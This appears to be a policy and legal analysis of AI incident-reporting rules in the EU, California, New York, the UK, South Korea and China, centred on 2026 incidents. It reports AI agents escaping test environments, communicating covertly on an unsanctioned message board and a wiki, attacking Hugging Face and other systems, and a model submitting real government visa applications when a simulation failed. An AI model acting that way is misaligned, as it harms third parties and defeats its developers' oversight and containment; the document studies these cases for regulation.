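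In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident, according to Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Next Web described it as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems.

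METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal the answers.

If each of the 1,200 agents had acted independently, with a one-in-10,000 chance of joining an attack, the expected number of attackers would have been 0.12. No plausible adjustment to that chance would explain 700 attackers. A provider with similar agents would need to add a scenario to its assessment in which agents find a way to communicate and then work together.

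Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable depends on the harm, which model caused it, and whether that model was already on the market.

### Was it a serious incident?

The break-in apparently killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. It could still qualify as serious harm to property, because a company may have to shut down, examine and rebuild some of its systems after an intrusion. If the agents reached users' personal data, the break-in may also have infringed data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

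The Code's five-day category fits much better, since it explicitly covers cyberattacks. But under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A company could therefore argue that a cyberattack is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four harms in Article 3(49). On that reading, the company would not have to report an agent that broke into a network and explored it without causing any of those harms.

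This argument follows the wording closely, but accepting it would make the reporting system much less useful. Cyber offence is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and a successful attack on a real company is better evidence of that risk than most tests. Signatories have also agreed to interpret their commitments in light of the aim to assess and reduce systemic risks, which favours reporting.

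### Which model did it?

The Hugging Face agents ran on two OpenAI models. The anonymous article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a weak source, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. If Sol was already on the EU market when the attack happened, OpenAI could not defend itself simply by pointing out that the other model was unreleased. OpenAI released Sol in July, the month of the attack, so Sol's status depends on whether the release came before the attack.

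It may be impossible to tell which model's agents did the damage, because hundreds of agents worked together. The Act's definition includes harm that an AI system leads to "indirectly", so Sol would probably be involved even if a single agent running on it only passed useful information to the others.

The unreleased model might also count as a version of Sol, which was already on the market, under the Commission's guidelines if OpenAI made it by training Sol further. If OpenAI trained it from scratch, the two would be separate models, and the unreleased one would not yet have been on the market.

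### Does the Act cover models in testing?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers who read this literally conclude that the Act does not cover what happened in the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their reading is simple. Legislators wanted researchers to be able to experiment without first going through a procedure designed for products, and an internal evaluation of an unreleased model is clearly testing.

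The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that attacks a real company has acted in the real world, but the definition fits a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic program, much better than an accident.

A better argument for covering the tests is that some of the Act's duties make little sense unless they begin before release. A company may have to notify the Commission of a model before training it, and Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. A model's escape from a test is one of the clearest examples of a development risk.

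The Code more explicitly covers development before a model reaches the market. Signatories commit to managing risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes that stage, and their commitment to report incidents uses the same phrase. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, but it can't extend the Act. If Article 2(8) excludes a test, a signatory that misses the five-day deadline for an incident during that test has broken its commitment but may not have broken the law.

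A court could reconcile these provisions by deciding that the duties begin when a model reaches the market but also cover how the provider developed it. The provider would then not have to report an escape from an early test at the time. But when it released the model, it would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of development, and the escape would be evidence that it had not. This reading would give Article 55(1)(b) some effect without ignoring Article 2(8).

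It would also leave the AI Office badly informed. The Office might first learn of an escape from the Model Report, months after other companies could have used the information to secure their own tests. If the provider decided the model was too dangerous to release, the Office might never learn of the escape.

Similar problems arise when a company uses an unreleased model for its own work. A company that has the model write its software or run its experiments is not obviously testing it, so Article 2(8) may not apply. But the model isn't on the market either. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, would exempt purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The most natural reading is that the exemption isn't meant for those models, though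 a recital can't create a duty that the articles leave out. The Code covers internal use directly by requiring signatories to determine that the risks are acceptable before they use a model themselves.

Because of these uncertainties, a small change in the facts could affect the duty to report. Suppose a company trains a new model from scratch, and during a test its agents enter another firm's network without damaging anything or reaching personal data. The company could argue both that there was no listed harm and that the Act excludes the test. If the agents did the same thing a month later, after the model's release, the company could make only the first argument.

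### When the deadline starts

If the five-day deadline applied to the Hugging Face break-in, it ran from when OpenAI became aware of its models' part in the attack. In such a case, an engineer might notice strange network traffic on Monday, a colleague might trace it to the agents on Wednesday, and senior managers might hear about it the following week. The Code refers only to the company becoming aware. Wednesday seems the most sensible starting point, because if the deadline ran from when senior managers heard, a company could postpone it by being slow to tell them.

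Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies informed the Commission of their incidents before announcing them. Either company could still have missed the deadline, because a company may take weeks to prepare an announcement. Brando Benifei's complaint about the corporate blog is compatible with Foo's report, since the companies briefed the Commission and he sits in the Parliament.

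Because the deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, companies have a reason not to look too hard. To counter this, the Code requires signatories to search for incidents involving their models in sources such as police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. According to the Code's preamble, the records of an incident are often scattered, and the company may have lost or overwritten some by the time it learns what happened.

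### What companies reported in other cases

The other incidents of 2026 show how much the reporting varied.

| Incident | When it happened | What the authorities learned from the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July | OpenAI notified the AI Office before the public announcement |
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems | Before 30 July | Anthropic briefed the Commission before the public announcement |
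| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | Spring | Reports conflict |
| OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry | May | The AI Office had no formal report by 18 September |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | Australia's government heard in September |
| An Anthropic model filed visa applications on a US government website | May and August | Anthropic told the US government, and made the case public in October |

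Anthropic's intrusions into three organisations most resemble the Hugging Face case, because they also happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic announced them on 30 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. They raise the same legal questions, but the answers could differ if the models were at different stages of release.

The visa applications involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was meant to complete a practice version of a form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications over the two months, none of which the department processed. This would be hard to call serious harm under Article 3(49), but it shows that a model may continue its task in the real world when the simulation fails, which is useful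 to know when deciding whether a test environment is safe.

News of the Australian case took longer to reach the people responsible for the system. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The EU's rules would have helped Australia little even if they clearly covered the breach, because Article 55(1)(c) requires a report to EU authorities, not the victim. The Act's third category also refers only to obligations under EU law. If an agent breached a French health portal in the same way, the exposure of patients' data could bring the case within that category.

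### The wiki and the missing warning

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other on wiki sites, including a German one. According to *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI had given these agents ordinary, harmless web searches to do. Outside researchers published the story in September. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and accepted that such incidents called for more openness.

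Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that OpenAI had already known about the episode for weeks. Mowshowitz argues that it knew even before the Hugging Face attack. His evidence includes visits to the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the agents' activity there stopped. If he is right, OpenAI waited more than five weeks to acknowledge the episode publicly, over twice the Code's longest deadline for an initial report.

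That would breach the Code only if the wiki episode was a serious incident, and it probably wasn't. Hennis goes through the Act's list and finds no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no apparent infringement of fundamental rights and little that resembles serious harm to property. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, also concludes that the Code's deadlines don't cover this kind of event.

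It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the episode. Hennis writes that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published 11 days later, reports that OpenAI had not. Euractiv is the better source because its journalist asked the Commission directly about OpenAI's reports, while Hennis was writing for a training company's blog. Regnier may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face.

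The wiki is still the best argument for requiring companies to report more than serious incidents. It did little damage, but agents had found a public place to communicate without permission. In July, agents that were supposed to be isolated used a message board before and during a much more harmful attack. If the AI Office had known about the wiki in June, it could have asked OpenAI whether its test environments could prevent such contact, and warned other providers to check theirs.

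A lower threshold could produce too many reports. Companies run enormous numbers of tests, and many agents do something odd. If providers had to report every failed attempt to leave a test environment, the AI Office's small staff could miss the important reports. The Code's treatment of near misses suggests a compromise in which providers would send short summaries of them at regular intervals and full reports only for serious incidents. At present, the Office learns of near misses mainly when they are relevant to a Model Report or a reported incident.

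### What outsiders found

Outside researchers also uncovered the RubyGems case. RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software components, so an attacker who took control of it could reach many other systems. On 11 September, the researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

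A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, though the article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. There was probably nothing to report if OpenAI's account is right, but the researchers' account would make it at least a near miss.

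In these cases, the companies told the Commission about incidents whose victims were likely to notice, and outsiders revealed the less noticeable ones. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report quite narrowly. There are too few cases to be sure of a pattern, and Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications is evidence against one. OpenAI has since published further cases, and on 16 September announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

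GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached and government evaluators. None of these sources depends on a reporting law. California also has a reporting law, but officials there decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its threshold. GovAI also criticises the EU's rules for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident. METR has findings on the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI agreed to an investigation, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI kept the wiki outside the investigation's potential scope. The AI Office can demand documents or access to a model, but it has to know what to ask for.

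### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission has not publicly explained how it interprets Article 2(8). According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the Commission's first requests for information had asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. This suggests that the Commission believes its powers cover at least some activity before release. But it may be asking because a weak test environment today suggests weak security around models already on the market.

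On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic".

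The Commission could make a case about risk assessment more easily than one about late reporting. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, and both companies briefed the Commission before they went public, so the Commission would have to prove exactly when each became aware. For the wiki and RubyGems, it would first have to show that there was a serious incident. But the attack by 700 agents on another company is strong evidence that OpenAI had not properly assessed or contained the risk.

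The Commission may still have difficulty fining OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after both break-ins. The companies could argue that it cannot punish them for conduct that ended before then. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the same weaknesses had continued after 2 August, which may be why it asked the companies in November what they had changed.

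## How the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries do it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so American officials are better placed than the AI Office to reach their staff, offices and unreleased models. But the United States has mostly left individual states to regulate frontier models, and their laws rely more on publication and reporting than on official tests. The United Kingdom tests models without a law, while South Korea and China have laws with quite different aims.

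| Place | Which models | What harm counts | Who assesses | What the authority can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP; others by designation | Systemic risks at EU level | The provider, then the AI Office if it chooses | Information, access, mitigation, withdrawal, fines |
| California | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | The developer | Publication and reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
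| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Those of large frontier developers | Same definition of a reportable incident as California | The developer | Registration, publication and reports, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal testing | Those that companies submit | Mainly risks to national security | A government centre, by agreement | Nothing under the agreements |
| United Kingdom | Those that companies submit | No legal definition | A government institute, by agreement | Nothing under the agreements |
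| South Korea | At least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with further conditions | Serious, widespread effects on life, safety or basic rights | The company | Documents, inspections and corrective orders, with small fines |
| China | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Mainly illegal or harmful content | The company or a firm it hires, then the regulator | Assessment, filing, explanations and suspension |

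Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below those of California and South Korea.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Under the Act, a frontier model is a foundation model, roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model, trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

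Most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue, including that of their affiliates, of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new model, report certain incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with revenue of $50 million could therefore train a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ignore its duties and face no penalty under this law.

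No Californian official can designate a model below the threshold, however dangerous it is. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

### Which cyberattacks are catastrophic?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

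- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

A weapons risk counts even if the model only helps a person, but a cyberattack risk generally counts only if the model acts without supervision, which excludes much of what the EU's Code covers. The following cases are invented.

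| Attack | Is it within the definition? |
|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to write exploits and direct each step of an attack on a hospital group, and 60 patients die | No, because people supervised the attack |
| A criminal names a power company and leaves the model to work alone for 15 hours, and it destroys $2 billion of equipment | Probably, though choosing the target might count as human intervention |
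| A model working alone attacks 300 firms separately, at a cost of $5 million each | Probably not, because no single incident costs more than $1 billion |
| A model working alone releases a self-spreading program that does $2 million of damage at each of 1,000 firms | Probably, if a court treats the outbreak as one incident |
| A model working alone breaks into a bank, which spends $100 million on repairs and loses $5 billion in share value | No, because lost share value does not count as property damage |

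The law doesn't define "meaningful" oversight or explain how to separate one incident from the next. "Property" includes intangible property, so stolen money or destroyed data could count. Lost income is less certain because it isn't obviously property. For example, a hospital that postpones operations for a month may lose far more in fees than it spends on replacing computers.

In the earlier hospital example, a model raised the number of successful attacks from six a year to 24, each costing €10 million. The Code would require the provider to analyse the extra attacks as a cyber offence risk. Under SB 53, they would not count as a catastrophic risk, even if the model acted alone, unless a single attack caused enough deaths or serious injuries.

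The requirement that the model act alone will exclude fewer attacks as models improve. OpenAI's Astra models completed the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated attack without human help, so a developer could hardly call an unsupervised attack unforeseeable. But the same attack might not meet the definition if a criminal checked the model's progress every hour.

### A company's own rules become enforceable

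California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards. According to a committee analysis from the California Assembly, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that never used outside assessors could apparently comply with that part of the law by saying so in its framework.

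Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for not following its published framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a court would find it harder to settle a dispute over a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, like OpenAI's, than one over a measurable tier, like METR's.

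A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not require it to wait before acting on the change, so it could loosen a limit, release a model the next day and publish the change and its justification four weeks later.

When a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act does less clearly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page provides a confidential channel for these summaries, and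 the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

The phrase "any assessment" is a weakness in SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that if a law requires companies to report their risk assessments but sets no minimum requirements for them, companies have a reason to assess less thoroughly or not at all. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a company's framework to cover internal use and the company to follow it, but the company still decides how demanding the framework is.

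SB 53 gives no official the power to test a model, inspect its weights or delay its release. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

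The Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is 0.005%. The EU's maximum for the same company is 600 times as high. Several violations would cost more, but the largest developers could probably treat one penalty as a minor expense.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

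- somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

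If thieves copy the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks but have not yet used it, the developer doesn't have to tell California, because nobody has been hurt. The EU's Code would require the developer to report the theft within five days.

The break-in at Hugging Face caused a similar difficulty. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena are more cautious. In their view, the first three categories did not apply because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. The fourth might have applied, since the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions during a test that was not meant to have them attack a real company. But the public evidence did not show whether the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI, and a break-in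 with little damage was weak evidence of a greater risk of mass harm.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer or official may need a detailed investigation to determine whether a model was deceptive, although reports are meant to provide that kind of information. They recommend that companies report loss of control and model theft even when no harm follows. This change is sensible, particularly because the initial report under SB 53 needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

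The law also leaves out near misses. According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and others (2026) compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act and found no way in either regime to add together related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. A developer whose agents escape ten times without hurting anyone could therefore have nothing to report, even if the escapes together form an alarming pattern.

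In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and put its confidential information at risk. The law would then cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It would not cover an agent that took over another company's computers to run its own calculations, unless confidential information was also at risk.

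SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already includes development and internal use, so the law does not ignore models before release. The bigger problem is how severe an incident has to be to meet that definition. Even if the law covered every stage of training, it would still miss most escapes unless the definition changed.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the register must exist by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California would have its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. On 18 September,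 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). These measures could make outside checks more reliable, but the register doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's testing practices more generally. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and the state has long used it against hazards such as pollution.

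The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as strictly controlled and constantly supervised. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

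For the state, the general laws have the advantage of not requiring 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or a company's compliance with its framework. A false assurance about the security of a test environment might fall outside both categories and still be a fraudulent business practice. A breach of SB 53 could in principle also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but California could win without proving such a breach.

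The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what the court treats as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). If it found that a misleading statement had wronged a million customers and counted each customer separately, they would total $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money and give up profits from the alleged practices.

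Court orders could matter more than the money. California wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. A judge could, for example, require better isolation of cyber tests and constant monitoring. SB 53 doesn't let officials order either measure. OpenAI said in August that it was already building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, so the dispute may be partly about whether those measures are enough and whether a court should supervise them.

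A lawsuit is a slow way to regulate a technology that changes every few months. The Attorney General served OpenAI with a subpoena, a compulsory demand for evidence, on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The AI Office can use its powers to obtain access to the model itself, and can do so before anyone has suffered an attack.

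### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office opened registration in November. A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law.

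New York's amended Act follows California's in most respects. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), they must also report incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed a version with maximum fines ten times as high.

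New York's three-day deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, will make less difference than it seems. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so a company that can argue in California that a break-in is not reportable can make the same argument in New York. The Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

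Registration is a more useful addition. New York will have a list of the companies it supervises and an office dedicated to them, whereas California receives its reports through an emergency agency with many other responsibilities.

### Federal tests and the fight over state laws

For a little over a year, the federal government also required reports. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to notify the Commerce Department of training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

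The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, so it could look for dangerous capabilities and suggest better safeguards. CAISI focuses on risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

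These agreements can produce good evidence, since government testers may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company does not. But they don't give CAISI the power to fine a company that withholds a model or to stop a release if the results are bad. Other parts of the government might put pressure on the company, for instance by refusing to buy its products, though the company would not know beforehand what it had to prove.

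Members of Congress and the White House have both tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

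In August 2026, The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked on a national law. States were already acting on their own, as California's lawsuit and New York's registration office showed three months later. OpenAI now says it wants Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on capabilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants the law to include a mechanism for pausing development and has suggested passing it in early 2027, after a new Congress takes office. In the meantime, OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become the national standard.

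Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, points out that some companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Their change of position is welcome if it lasts, but a federal law could still be weaker than the state laws it replaces.

There is a good case for federal regulation. A model that threatens a power grid in Texas is not just California's concern, and Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. SB 53 allows California to let developers follow a federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's own, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. But overriding the state laws before Congress agrees on a replacement would remove duties that companies have now without replacing them.

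### The United Kingdom tests by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model, require a safeguard or delay a release. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it can tell them what it finds, advise ministers and publish some of the results.

This arrangement has worked better than you would expect from its legal basis. AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the European Commission was still trying to get access to the model in May. AISI also tested OpenAI's Astra models with their safeguards off, access that the Commission might have to order. Companies have reasons to cooperate because they get expert testing, advice from people who work with the intelligence agencies, and the credibility of an outside assessment.

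A company has less reason to cooperate when it expects a bad result or is in a hurry. It might offer one model but not another, limit the testing time or refuse to let AISI publish, and AISI would have no legal remedy. AISI may also hesitate to criticise a model because it needs the company's goodwill to test the next one. The public can't easily tell how often companies withhold access, because there are no results to publish when a test doesn't take place.

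In July 2024, the United Kingdom's new Labour government announced that it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a planned bill would make companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an independent body. As of December 2026, the country had no such law.

Making the commitments binding would not be enough if the law required companies to provide access but gave nobody the power to act on the results. AISI could then find that a model was dangerous but be unable to stop its release. The government would need to decide whether to give that power to AISI or to a separate authority that would use AISI's evidence. A separate authority might be better for the testing, since engineers may speak more openly to evaluators who can't fine their employer.

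### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea's Framework Act on artificial intelligence came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold set by presidential decree. The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must also submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

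Under South Korea's decree, Article 32 applies only to systems that reach a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, use the most advanced technology, and pose risks that could seriously and widely affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. In the EU, by contrast, a provider above the compute threshold has to persuade the Commission that its model should be exempt. When the South Korean Act took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met all the conditions.

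If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and send officials to investigate, and it can order the company to correct or stop the violation. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. A foreign developer is more likely to comply to protect its reputation and its Korean business than to avoid a fine of this size.

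South Korea's rules fit the hacking model better than California's do. Under Article 32, a developer that met the conditions would have to consider attacks in which a human directs the model, and many small attacks as well as a single enormous one. But the Act doesn't prescribe scenarios, external testing or safety margins, as the EU's Code does. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 documents from several jurisdictions, including South Korea's Act, and found that rules on risk assessment often had a detailed structure but gave too little guidance on how to carry out the assessments.

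### China's filings and security assessments

China regulates services more than models. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public there. The measures set no compute threshold, so coverage doesn't depend on a model's size.

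Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm with the authorities. The provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire another firm, but in practice the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews a public chatbot before it launches. This gives it more control over a launch than the AI Office has, because providers in the EU don't need permission to launch.

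The assessment mostly concerns what the service writes. A national standard in force since November 2025 grew out of technical requirements published the previous year, which list 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values"
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as revealing business secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- unreliable answers in services that need high accuracy, such as medical advice

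Under those requirements, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In one check, people examine the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. A separate set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. These requirements are more specific than anything in SB 53 or the EU's Code, and a regulator can easily check them. But the results would reveal little about whether a model could break into a network. None of the five groups measures hacking skill, and a model that can carry out a 32-step attack can still score well on a list of questions.

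A 90% pass rate is also low for dangerous requests. If a model gave an unacceptable answer one time in ten, a person who tried ten differently worded requests would have a 65% chance of getting at least one such answer, assuming the attempts were independent.

In China, providers must cooperate with inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. The authorities can penalise them under the country's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and can order a service to stop. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that a company can incur several penalties under such overlapping rules for one decision by an AI system.

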